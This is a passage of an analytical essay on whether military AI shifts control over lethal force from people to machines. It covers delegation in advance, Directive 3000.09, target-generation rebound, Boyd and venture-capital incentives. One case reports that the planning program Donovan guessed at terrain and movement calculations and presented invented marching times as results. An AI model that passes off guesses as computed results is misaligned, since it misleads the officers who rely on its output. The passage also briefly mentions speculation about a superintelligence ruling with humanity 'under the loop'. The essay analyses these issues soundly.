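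The political scientist James Johnson distinguishes a machine's prediction that a vehicle is a launcher from a person's judgement about whether to strike it. He expects the line between prediction and judgement to blur as people base more of their judgements on machine predictions, which would make it harder for governments to set limits on AI in command. He calls this a slippery-slope argument, and such an argument needs a reason why an armed force could not limit its reliance on machines along the way.

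The phrase "from people to machines" also leaves out the people who shape the software. When control moves into software, part of it passes to the developers who write the ranking rules, the workers who label images and the officers who set the thresholds. They influence a strike on a truck more than they would have in 1950, but they make their decisions months earlier, without knowing about that truck. An investigator who asks why the wrong vehicle was at the top of the target list may need to question them as well as the officer who approved the strike.

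### Centralised command as the main cause

DeLanda's examples already suggest that he blames centralised command more than limited attention. Gareth Branwyn, reviewing the book for Wired in 1993, read it the same way, as a history of the American military's habit of centralising decisions. DeLanda confirmed this reading in *1000 Years of War*, a 2003 interview with the online journal CTHEORY. He described the tendency of military organisations to get "humans out of the loop" as one of his book's themes and said that he had strongly criticised it. He wanted soldiers in the field who have real-time information to hold more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. He had argued for this in his only live lecture to the military, probably the 1998 talk that Tyler lists at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies.

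His reason was partly moral. In his view, the danger begins when central planners, who do not go to war, make the decisions, because soldiers who kill and die are never so careless. "Never" is too strong, since soldiers in the field have also massacred civilians, sometimes against orders. His practical reason is more convincing. If only people at the centre understand how an army's equipment works, the army becomes brittle, because nobody in the field can repair or adapt the equipment.

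The interviewers also asked DeLanda about a strike in Yemen in which an American drone killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda. He answered that the predatory machines he had warned about had not yet emerged, since a person was guiding the drone remotely. He was right about that drone, but the wider claim was doubtful even then, because Israel had already exported the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at radars it detects, with no pilot to pick the target. DeLanda saw something new in the movement of intelligence into cheap equipment. Armed forces that had once bought expensive smart bombs were fitting satellite-guidance kits to ordinary ones.

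DeLanda compared centralisation to phosphorus, which feeds soil in small amounts and poisons it in large ones. He said that only social experiments could show how much is too much, which implies that he did not think the outcome was fixed.

The difference between DeLanda's cause and the one that supporters of military AI cite affects what a force can do about the problem. His explanation and remedy fit a shortage of attention much better than a shortage of time. Each person's attention is limited, so a force can relieve an overloaded headquarters by letting more people decide. If ten local commanders each handle the trucks in their own district, none of them needs to follow all the feeds at once. They may well strike the same truck twice or miss a pattern that spans two districts, which is the usual argument for a headquarters. But when a missile will hit a ship in half a minute, moving the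 decision from an admiral to a sailor saves only the time it takes to call the admiral.

### Arguments that start from human limits

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the classic argument that people can lose control of machines that act faster than they do. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he rejected the idea that people can always control a machine because they built it. Even if they can understand everything the machine does, they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it despite having full control of the brakes.

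Wiener's point is that a person can correct a machine only if noticing the problem, understanding it and acting on it take less time in total than the machine needs to do something irreversible. Suppose a bomb takes 40 seconds to fall and the crew can steer it away until impact. If an analyst needs 20 seconds to spot a bus beside the target truck, 10 to be sure of it and 15 to reach the crew, she is five seconds too late. A faster radio might save the passengers, and so might dropping the bomb from higher up, so that it takes longer to fall.

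Wiener concluded that when people are too slow to intervene, they must make sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight by playing war games and wins on points while destroying the country it was meant to protect. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that year that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' intentions. This doesn't answer the argument about time, because a gun can follow its program exactly and still shoot down the wrong aircraft before anyone notices that the program was badly written. Wiener did not think disaster inevitable, since careful people can examine a machine's purpose in advance. His argument therefore partly supports those who defend human command through orders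 given beforehand, although he doubted that people are good at stating what they want.

The French theorist Paul Virilio was concerned more with governments than with operators. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he argued that faster weapons shrink the time available for political decisions. By his figures, the superpowers had about 15 minutes' warning of a nuclear attack in 1962, and Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the American warning to 30 seconds. The second figure looks exaggerated, since a missile from Cuba needed several minutes to reach Washington, although the main American warning radars faced north and might have detected it late. Virilio thought that if warning fell below a minute, no head of state would have time to reflect and decide, and states would automate their defences.

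Virilio adds that speed can remove political control while soldiers are still at their posts. A cabinet or parliament needs hours or days to deliberate, so it loses its say long before the officer at the console does. Although his tone is fatalistic, he read the 1972 arms-control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an attempt to preserve time for human decisions. Missile submarines also gave governments more time, because a government whose submarines can retaliate after an attack has less need to respond within minutes.

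Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued in "Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking" (*Parameters*, the Army War College's journal, winter 2001–02) that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that the environment they operated in would be too complex for people to follow. He added that the large volume of data would make it even harder for people to intervene.

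Adams's argument rests partly on the number of weapons, which can limit human control even when no single weapon is fast. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each attack by a swarm of 1,000 small robots, approving them all takes nearly three hours. Adding officers or approving attacks in groups would shorten this, but an officer who approves a hundred attacks at once knows less about each. In Adams's account, people keep the broad choices, such as whether to start a system and for what purpose, and lose the detailed ones. He found the logic that leads to full autonomy hard to escape. A quarter of a century later, the record is mixed. Ships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes, but in Ukraine, the busiest drone war so far, operators still control lethal decisions.

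The military theorist Ben Zweibelson took the argument furthest in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023). The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like the slow calls of whales. Zweibelson replaces "out of the loop" with "behind the loop", which suggests a person who has fallen behind the process. He expects people to move gradually from in the loop to on it and then behind it, as hypersonic missiles and swarms outpace them. Some systems may mix these roles, such as a defence he describes that fires at incoming rockets immediately but waits for a person's decision when it detects something as large as an aircraft.

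Zweibelson illustrates the problem of volume with Twitter, which then carried more than 500 million posts a day and relied on software to remove much of the spam. At five seconds a post, almost 87,000 people would have to work eight-hour shifts every day to read everything once. He concedes that deleting spam differs greatly from killing people. A platform can restore a post that its software deleted by mistake, so it can accept an error rate that would be too high for a weapon.

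Zweibelson also notes that debates about where people must stay in the kill chain assume that human judgement is better than the machine's. If general AI, meaning a system that matches people at every kind of task, came to judge better than people and not only faster, that reason for keeping people would disappear. Other reasons might survive, such as the need for someone to bear responsibility. He also speculates about a single superintelligent system that governs civilisation, with humanity "under the loop". He calls such developments hypothetical and probably many decades away, if they are possible at all.

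He is inconsistent about whether the shift is inevitable. He writes that competitors will surely build whatever one side refuses to build, "ensuring a perpetual AI arms race". But he also says the use of autonomous weapons against swarms depends on whether "militaries and their political oversight concur with the risks", and he expects people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He doesn't count how many systems have moved from one position to another, so the gradual shift he describes is a forecast. His image of operators "falling off the loop" also makes the change sound like an accident, when a sailor ends up behind the loop because someone switched the gun to automatic, usually after having time to think about it.

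## The case that people stay in command

An officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic has made a decision about force, even if she can't intervene once a missile appears. Defenders of human command build much of their case on such earlier decisions. They also argue that when machines take over one part of a decision, the parts left to people matter more.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed the economic side of the case. In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), they concluded that relying more on AI will make the human element in war "even more important, not less". Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, contrasted their view with that of policymakers who assume that automated systems could replace soldiers.

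### Cheap prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from available information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a picture as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement means deciding how much to value each outcome. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, but people still have to make the judgements.

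A decision to strike needs both a prediction and a judgment about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose software puts the probability that a truck is a missile launcher at 85 percent, and leaving the truck alone counts as zero. One officer thinks hitting a civilian truck would be four times as bad as destroying a launcher would be good. She should strike at any probability above 80 percent, the point where expected gain and expected harm balance (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). Another officer thinks it would be nine times as bad, so he should hold fire unless the probability is above 90 percent. At 85 percent, she should strike and he should not, and they can't settle whether four or nine is right by watching more video of the truck.

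When a product gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as with bread and butter, the example in Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Similarly, if software can assess a thousand vehicles a day where analysts managed fifty, someone has to decide what to do about a thousand vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence in War* describes the same pattern in earlier military technology. Guided weapons let smaller forces do the work of massed bombing, but choosing precise targets required larger headquarters and better-educated staff.

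However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who worked out the model behind this economic theory, found that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex situations, the effect of better prediction also depends heavily on whether it allows people to automate the decision. In war, an officer who finds a strike so hard to weigh that he falls back on a standing rule won't think harder because the prediction improved. And if a commander can write down beforehand how she weighs the outcomes, the machine may be able to act without anyone making a decision at the time.

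People can be important without being in control. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war, and they expect uncertainty, friction and constant controversy as a result. Their argument shows that armed forces using AI will need more judgement, but not that they will have it. They also expect enemies to attack that judgement by poisoning data, spreading disinformation and stirring up moral disputes within an alliance.

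### Four kinds of task

In their account, how much a machine can safely take over depends on whether the data are plentiful and reliable, and on how hard it is for people to say what they want. The 2020 paper combines these conditions into four cases. The general examples below are theirs, and the specific ones have been added here.

| Data | Judgement | Result | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
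| Plentiful | Clear | Machines have the advantage | Logistics and administration: reordering spare parts from complete stock records |
| Sparse | Clear | Automation is risky | Targeting error: a weapon ordered to destroy launchers, whose developers had few pictures of launchers in towns |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together | Intelligence and planning: working out from months of intercepted calls which headquarters to attack first |
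| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Strategy and command: deciding whether to trust an enemy's offer of a ceasefire |

The risky case is the easiest to misjudge because a clear order can lead people to overlook weak data. "Destroy missile launchers" sounds like a task for a machine, even when the data are poor. A task can also move from one case to another without any change in the software. For example, a ship's gun has good radar data on the open sea, where a fast object flying straight at the ship is probably a missile. The same radar picture is harder to interpret near a coast with civilian air traffic.

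Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to deliberately make tasks harder for machines. If software becomes good at recognising launchers, for example, the enemy might fire from converted container lorries. They conclude that poor data and difficult judgement, the conditions that suit machines least, are also the most likely in military operations. This is an informed expectation, since they did not count how many military tasks involve those conditions. They also wrote before language models could draft a plan and argue for it. Staff can now get machine help with tasks that Goldfarb and Lindsay left to people.

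### Deciding in advance

When people can state their judgement precisely, a commander can delegate to a machine by deciding in advance what it may do, where and for how long. Defenders of human command say that she has still decided on the use of force, but earlier and about a class of targets instead of a single one.

Armed forces have handed limited control to machines for decades. In *Beyond Targeting*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall that early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by matching the ground below to stored maps. The crew no longer steered the missile but still chose its target, and so kept more control than a commander who delegates that choice to a machine.

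Suppose an air commander expects more missile trucks to leave their sheds tonight, and expects jamming to cut the link to any drone she sends. She orders the launch of two drones that each carry one warhead and choose their own targets, on these terms:

- **Target:** only vehicles that the software matches to one type of launcher.
- **Area:** a rectangle of eight kilometres by five, north of the motorway and outside the town.
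- **Duration:** from 7 p.m. to 9 p.m., after which a drone that has not attacked disarms itself and flies home.
- **Acceptable harm:** no attack if the camera shows another vehicle or a person on foot within 60 metres.

The commander has chosen what to destroy, how much danger to bystanders to accept and when that danger ends. By sending two drones, she has also limited the number of attacks to two. The drones determine which vehicle to hit, when and from which direction, so if a launcher leaves its shed at 7:40, she will hear about it only afterwards. They also determine whether what the camera detects meets her criteria. This matters most because all her limits except those on time and area depend on it.

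The limits on area and time do much to protect civilians. Suppose 40 long civilian lorries an hour cross the rectangle, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a launcher. In two hours the drones would pass over 80 lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 55 percent. If the commander halves the area and cuts the time to 30 minutes, the drones pass over about ten lorries and the chance falls to just under 10 percent. Real errors would probably cluster, since the software could make the same mistake with every lorry in a convoy of similar timber lorries. Still, commanders have judged the risk only if they know roughly what these figures are and accept one of them.

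In this example she keeps the authority to order force and considerable influence over the outcome. But she cannot stop a particular attack while the link is jammed. Defenders of delegation accept that loss because they think the earlier decision makes up for it.

Delegation in advance also affects who in an armed force makes decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that when people can specify their judgement beforehand, one judgement covers many situations, which gives an organisation a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. DeLanda criticised this kind of centralisation, although here a person still holds the power. When people can't specify their judgement beforehand, junior soldiers have to judge case by case, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to happen often in war. They want front-line soldiers who can tell whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, weigh the local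 politics, and reprogram the software when something unforeseen happens, though it is hard to imagine an army having enough soldiers with all these skills.

### Moving the thinking around

Most military AI is decision support. For these systems, the claim that people stay in command depends on what staff do once software has taken over the sorting. Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, observed four years of experiments with AI-supported targeting at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that the software does more than speed up the work, because it changes how thinking is divided between people and machines. Machines do more of the sorting and matching. Staff spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time testing what it means and deciding how much risk to accept.

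He illustrates this with software that flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Without the software, the staff might have dismissed the pattern. Instead, they suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They then use the software to look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either explanation.

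Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data and computing power can often help find, while a mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, may remain open however much data the staff collect. Machines are already very useful for puzzles, but commanders remain responsible for judging mysteries. Pfaff reaches this division after watching a headquarters at work, and it closely matches Goldfarb and Lindsay's.

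His monograph also contains some of the best support for the opposing view. He leaves the commander with ultimate authority over attacks, but elsewhere describes decision authority as "shared across humans, machines, and the operational environment". He writes that AI shapes what people see, what they notice and what they find plausible. As generative models improve, he expects machines to do some of the interpretation too, such as inferring a formation's purpose. He also warns that people who hand over more of the thinking can lose the skill to do it and the ability to tell when the software has gone wrong.

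One of Pfaff's cases shows how that could happen. Donovan, a planning program from the company Scale AI, could not calculate with terrain and movement rates, so it guessed when a user asked about them. An officer who assumed that it had done the calculation might spend his extra thinking time on the wording of a plan whose marching times were invented. Pfaff wants designers to show uncertainty and to measure how well software and staff together form and revise explanations. These are proposals for building such systems, and they don't yet show that staff judge better with them.

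Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for places outside targeting where software could give staff more time. Their larger example is the 72-hour cycle in which an air headquarters plans its daily missions. Planners match hundreds of targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. They do much of this work with target lists kept in spreadsheets and slides, so an officer with an old copy may plan an attack on a site that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. A shared, continuously updated system would reduce that risk.

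They think scheduling software like that used by parcel companies could draft the allocation of aircraft in minutes. With human review, that step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Experienced people would still choose weapons and plan individual missions. They also think software could produce a delivery plan for artillery ammunition in minutes. Staff could use the time saved to respond faster, or to spend longer reviewing the plan and exploring alternatives.

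These are projections about software that does not exist yet, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identify a serious obstacle. Much of the necessary data, such as which pilots are qualified to fire which missile, sits in the files of individual units. Even if the software works, staff get more time to think only if their commander lets them keep it. If a headquarters saves ten hours but attacks ten hours sooner, its staff have no extra time for judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated because newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. A commander in that position would probably use the saved time to strike sooner, and the brief lists pressure to cut both time and people among the risks.

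### What officials have promised

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

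The more precise parts of the 2023 text amount to delegation in advance. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt. The commander's two drones could satisfy these rules if they passed review and testing. The protection lasts only as long as the policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

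Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, went further during the campaign against Iran. In a post on 11 March 2026, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. Taken literally, this would rule out the two drones, which pick both the vehicle and the moment to strike. It would also rule out the automatic guns on his own ships, so he presumably meant planned strikes. In the next sentence he praised AI tools for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His promise concerns who gives the order, so an officer could keep it while having far less time to consider each decision.

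Governments have also discussed limits in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2023 report, the convention's group of experts listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, which closely resemble the terms of the example order. The states then asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. As of early October, that conference has not met, so the talks have no final outcome. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, and both Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now a commander who delegates to a machine is bound by the general law of war and her own country's policy.

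### What nobody foresaw

People who think control is shifting to machines reply that a commander's earlier judgement can't cover what she did not foresee. Suppose a local ceasefire takes effect at 7:30 p.m. At 7:50 a launcher's crew drives towards a collection point to hand the vehicle over, with a white sheet tied to the cab. The truck is the right type, inside the area and within the time limit, and nobody else is near it, so the drone attacks. The commander would have called off the attack, and so would almost any pilot who saw the sheet. She gave the order with launchers on their way to fire in mind, but the drone applied it to a crew that was surrendering.

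She could add a rule about white sheets next time, but she can't write rules for events she hasn't imagined. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, explains the problem in Donald Rumsfeld's famous terms. AI works best on "known knowns", where the data are rich and people have good reason to trust the predictions. It is poorly suited to gaps in knowledge, whether or not people are aware of them. The economists add "unknown knowns", where a machine gives a confident answer that is wrong.

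Defenders answer that no commander has ever foreseen everything when giving an order. An artillery officer can't call back a shell if a family walks into the field while it is in the air, but people still regard the decision to fire as the officer's. On this view, whether a person stays in command depends on how much can change between the decision and its effect. Little can change during the two minutes that a ship's gun runs on automatic against a missile attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme also implies that a commander shouldn't delegate at all where she can't specify her judgement. And designers can make a weapon hold fire by default whenever it meets a situation its orders don't cover.

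This answer is convincing for the gun and much less so for the drones. Defaulting to restraint works only if the software can detect that the situation is unusual. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect AI failures automatically are generally lacking, and that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. Even a perfect classifier would not help in the ceasefire case, because the vehicle really is a launcher. A recall signal would save the crew if it got through, but the commander delegated the decision because she expected jamming to cut the link.

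The remaining option is to tighten the limits, which makes the drones less useful militarily. If they search half the area for a quarter of the time, they pass over an eighth as many civilian lorries. They also pass over an eighth as many launchers, assuming launchers appear evenly across the area and the evening. A commander whose own troops are under missile fire will have strong reasons to widen the limits again, and the wider they are, the more her order will cover situations she never considered.

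## The case that armed forces create the overload and the haste themselves

Some critics of military AI argue that armed forces create the overload and the haste themselves. A person can watch only so much video and decide only so fast, but an armed force chooses how many cameras it flies, whom it wants to hit and how soon. A commander who flies her drones over a smaller area for less of the evening, for example, reduces the number of trucks somebody will have to judge. People are too few and too slow only relative to such choices, so a force could also relieve the shortage by choosing differently.

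Budgets are one such choice. According to *Potential impact of artificial intelligence on the emerging world order*, funding for Project Maven rose by 580 percent from 2018 to 2019. The Pentagon could have spent the money on more analysts or flown fewer drones, though soldiers who depend on a drone overhead would have objected to fewer flights.

### Who counts as a target

In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman traces the overload to decades of American military purchases. She argues that the Pentagon found it easier to build sensors, storage and data links than to turn their output into intelligence that anyone could act on. Officials then offered AI as the remedy for the surplus data.

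She finds the same reasoning in a 1997 report to the US Air Force by Mica Endsley, later its chief scientist, and a colleague. They assumed a foreign policy under which American forces would fight far from home, wherever an enemy appeared, and concluded that the forces would need fresh information from any point on the globe. To cope with the resulting "huge volume of data", they suggested linking sensors directly to weapons.

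Suchman mainly objects that a force cannot determine who is a lawful target by collecting more data. The law of war protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it protects fighters who surrender. Where fighters wear no uniform, analysts infer a man's status from what he does and whom he meets. Suppose a man often visits a house where fighters eat. Another ten hours of video will show more visits, but not whether he is a fighter, a relative or a tradesman. To decide that, analysts need knowledge of the town and a rule about what counts as taking part.

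People write such rules, sometimes very broadly. Suchman cites a 2012 report in *The New York Times* that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Software trained on records kept that way would learn this rule along with the faces and vehicles, and training it on more such records would raise its confidence scores without making it more accurate.

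Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, has given the best answer to this. In 2021 he described a study of almost 1,000 engagements in Afghanistan, in which misidentification caused half of the attacks on people or places that forces should have spared. Humans made all of those mistakes. Work granted that nobody had yet proved AI would identify targets better, but he called it a moral imperative to pursue the idea. Some misidentifications are errors about objects, such as mistaking a shovel for a rifle, and more or better images can help with those. Suchman's objection is strong for the man at the house but weak for the missile truck, because whether the truck is a launcher is a simple question of fact.

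An airstrike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, in 2009 shows how people can also create haste. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered around them. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, followed the scene through grainy video from an American bomber until the bomber left to refuel. He could get more aircraft only by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy and under imminent threat. He did so, although no troops were there. The crews of the F-15s that arrived repeatedly questioned the order, and the German controller told them everybody on the ground was hostile. The bombs killed more than 100 people, most of them probably civilians.

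The trucks were stuck, so Klein had plenty of time to think. He had a reason to declare an emergency because the rules reserved aircraft for emergencies. Supporters of better sensors can fairly reply that both the bomber and the F-15s' infrared cameras produced poor images. But Klein also knew that the pilots had doubts, which took no effort to find out, and he overrode them.

### Moral judgement at machine speed

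In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz treats moral judgement as a skill and writes that "Ethics takes time and practice." An officer gets that practice by deciding hard cases without knowing the right answer and feeling responsible for the result. When software sorts the cases beforehand and he has to answer in seconds, he gets less practice and the skill fades. He then becomes more willing to leave hard decisions to the machine, and headquarters begin to treat moral questions as settings that an engineer can adjust.

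Schwarz's example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam. The program checks a proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then displays whether firing is permitted. An operator can click to see the reason, such as damage to cultural property, and can override a refusal if a second operator agrees. Schwarz points out that the program could not warn the operators that it had mistaken a fighter laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that somebody had set the limit for civilian deaths too high. They would see "permission granted" and have little time to question it.

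Schwarz argues from philosophy and research on civilian computing, and she doesn't measure how anyone's judgement changes over a year at such a screen. Researchers could give the same difficult cases to officers from fast and slow headquarters and compare their reasoning. There is also an argument for speed, since a program that denies permission to fire may stop a tired crew from firing.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept much of her account of judgement and draw a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that no rule book can capture what an experienced officer notices, but they think that people with well-trained judgement and some knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even when they cannot see how it reaches its results. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. If so, a headquarters has to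 ration it, because officers who use it on 400 routine approvals will have less left for the difficult one.

### The rebound

Economists speak of a rebound when a saving leads people to use more of what they saved. A driver who buys an economical car may drive further and burn some of the petrol he meant to save. The equivalent in targeting, with staff time in place of petrol, would go as follows:

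1. A force installs software that examines footage faster than its analysts can.
2. The software produces more candidate targets, because it covers footage that nobody used to watch.
3. Someone must review each candidate, to establish what it is, who is nearby and whether it is on the no-strike list.
4. The reviewers fall behind or spend less time on each one.
5. Commanders take the queue as proof that people are too slow, and buy software for the review as well.
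6. Because the force can now process more footage, it buys more sensors, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose four reviewers work eight hours a day and need 30 minutes to review each candidate target. They can review 64 a day, and analysts send them 50. If sorting software raises that number to 400 a day, the four reviewers have less than five minutes for each. The force would need 25 reviewers to keep spending 30 minutes on each target.

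Suchman comes close to describing this cycle when she writes that the growth of data creates a need for more connections and analytical tools, which "exacerbate the very complexity that they aspire to tame". She sees similar reasoning in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. The commissioners warned that AI would shrink decision times from minutes to seconds and "tax the limits of human cognition", and recommended that the United States develop more autonomous weapons. Their reasoning is less circular than she suggests, because they expected China to build such systems too.

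A force can break the cycle by hiring reviewers, capping the number of candidates or making the software more selective. The cycle also ends when the targets run out. If an enemy has twelve launchers, even perfect software can find no more than twelve. A rebound needs a category of targets that can keep growing, and "people who associate with militants" can grow much further than "missile launchers".

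The size of the effect could be measured in staff hours. If the software saves analysts 100 hours a week and the extra candidates take 60 hours to review, the rebound is 60 percent and the staff still save 40 hours. The software makes the overload worse only if the rebound exceeds 100 percent, because the staff then have more work than before.

To test whether armed forces create the overload themselves, a headquarters would have to record how much footage it collects, how many candidate targets it gets, how long each review takes and how many candidates reviewers reject, both before and after the software arrives. It would also need the written reasons for its next software purchase. The explanation would gain support if candidates multiplied, reviews got shorter and officials cited the queue when they asked for more software. A steady number of candidates and longer reviews would count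 against it. Fighting can also intensify for other reasons, so the force should introduce the software at some headquarters months before others and compare them. Suchman argues from official documents and past operations and gives no such figures. The high target numbers reported from Gaza and Iran are consistent with software multiplying candidates, but they cannot establish the rest of the explanation without data on reviews and purchases.

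### What Boyd meant by "faster"

People who want quicker decisions often appeal to John Boyd, with some justification. Slightly East of New (2015) quotes his remark that "a faster tempo or rhythm than an adversary" leaves the adversary unable to keep up with events. But the site adds that there are times to operate much more slowly.

Several of John Boyd's readers think that armed forces have turned his point about rhythm relative to the enemy's into a demand for absolute speed. Paul Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, makes this complaint in *Shaping and Adapting* and warns against "acting for the sake of acting". A passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) explains that changing pace helps to stop an enemy from recognising a pattern. In *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, the historian Brian Price (2023) gives the example of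 insurgents who fight slowly, keep the initiative and outlast a quicker army. He also quotes the American joint planning manual, which tells commanders that slowing down is sometimes an advantage.

These readers put orientation first because faster processing of a misunderstood situation "may simply hasten an inappropriate decision", as the Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) puts it. Boyd started from the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters did surprisingly well against the MiG-15. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, reports his conclusion that the F-86's cockpit gave its pilot a wider view, so the pilot could tell where his opponent was and where the opponent might go next. Other accounts add that powered controls let the F-86 change from one manoeuvre to another more quickly, so both those who stress orientation and those who stress speed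 can cite the case.

Reading Boyd correctly doesn't settle what a force should buy. Even if he had consistently praised speed, he could have been wrong. Work told the commission in 2021 that orientation was the crucial step, and took this as a reason for AI, which he thought would help people understand "an avalanche and tsunami of data". Suchman would answer that orientation also depends on culture and experience, which more data does not provide.

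### Action bias

Action bias is a preference for acting over waiting, even when waiting would work better. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) found it in football. In 286 penalty kicks, goalkeepers stayed in the middle of the goal only about 6 percent of the time. They stopped a third of the shots when they stayed and roughly one in seven when they dived. The comparison is rough because so few stayed, and kickers would aim for the corners if goalkeepers stayed more often. The researchers plausibly suggest that goalkeepers dive because one who lets in a goal while standing still looks as though he didn't try.

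Schwarz argues that screens can produce the same preference. She draws on work by Michael Dieter and David Gauthier, who show that designers often build interfaces to prompt action. The red symbol on a phone, for example, trains its owner to expect a message and open it. She admits that researchers have studied military screens too little, so the step from phones to targeting is an inference.

A program that lists ten trucks with an "approve" button beside each gives an officer ten ways to act. He might learn more by following one truck overnight to the depot that supplies it, but a strike produces a result he can report by morning. Designers could add a "keep watching" button, and commanders could ask each week what their staff had learned by waiting.

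### Who gains from speed

Some suppliers of military AI have a financial interest in haste. Schwarz (2025) explains in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* why this is especially true of venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and aim to sell them at a large profit within about ten years. Most of the companies disappoint, and about 6 percent of deals yield 60 percent of the returns. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups and only two succeed, each of those two must return 30 times the investment for the fund to triple its $200 million.

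A start-up also has to persuade investors every 12 to 18 months that it is worth more than before, while an armed force may take years to test and buy a weapon. Investors therefore gain if the force buys sooner, and Schwarz describes how they lobby for faster buying and promote a picture of future war that suits their products. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, counted about 2,000 deals worth $100 billion in American defence technology since 2021. She told an event held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution. In Europe, venture investment in defence grew by around 130 percent in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

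People from the industry have also advised the government on how much to buy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 and then the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included current and former executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission asked Congress for much more spending on AI. Suchman thinks its members had an interest in recommending this. They also knew the technology, and advisers with a stake in the outcome may still be right, but such a commission is unlikely to recommend collecting less data.

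Officials now also have career reasons to hurry. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the Pentagon's leading AI projects and called them the new benchmarks for programmes across the department. He promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Project leaders must report to two senior officials every month, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). A manager who spends three months finding out why her software mistakes timber lorries for launchers may have to justify the delay at each monthly report.

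Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts AI instead of by reliability. The department's orders do create that incentive, but they aren't evidence that anyone has skipped a test or lost a post because of it. They mostly concern how fast the department adopts software, not how fast it approves strikes, though an officer whose superiors regularly praise speed may feel pressure to approve strikes faster too.

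### What the opponent chooses

The strongest reply to all these critics is that opponents also set the pace. Price observes that drones, satellites and long-range missiles have made it dangerous for troops to gather, and more dangerous the longer they stay together. He cites the Ukrainian rocket attack on a Russian barracks at Makiivka at the end of 2022. The Russian commander who chose to fill the building had no control over how quickly Ukraine could find it.

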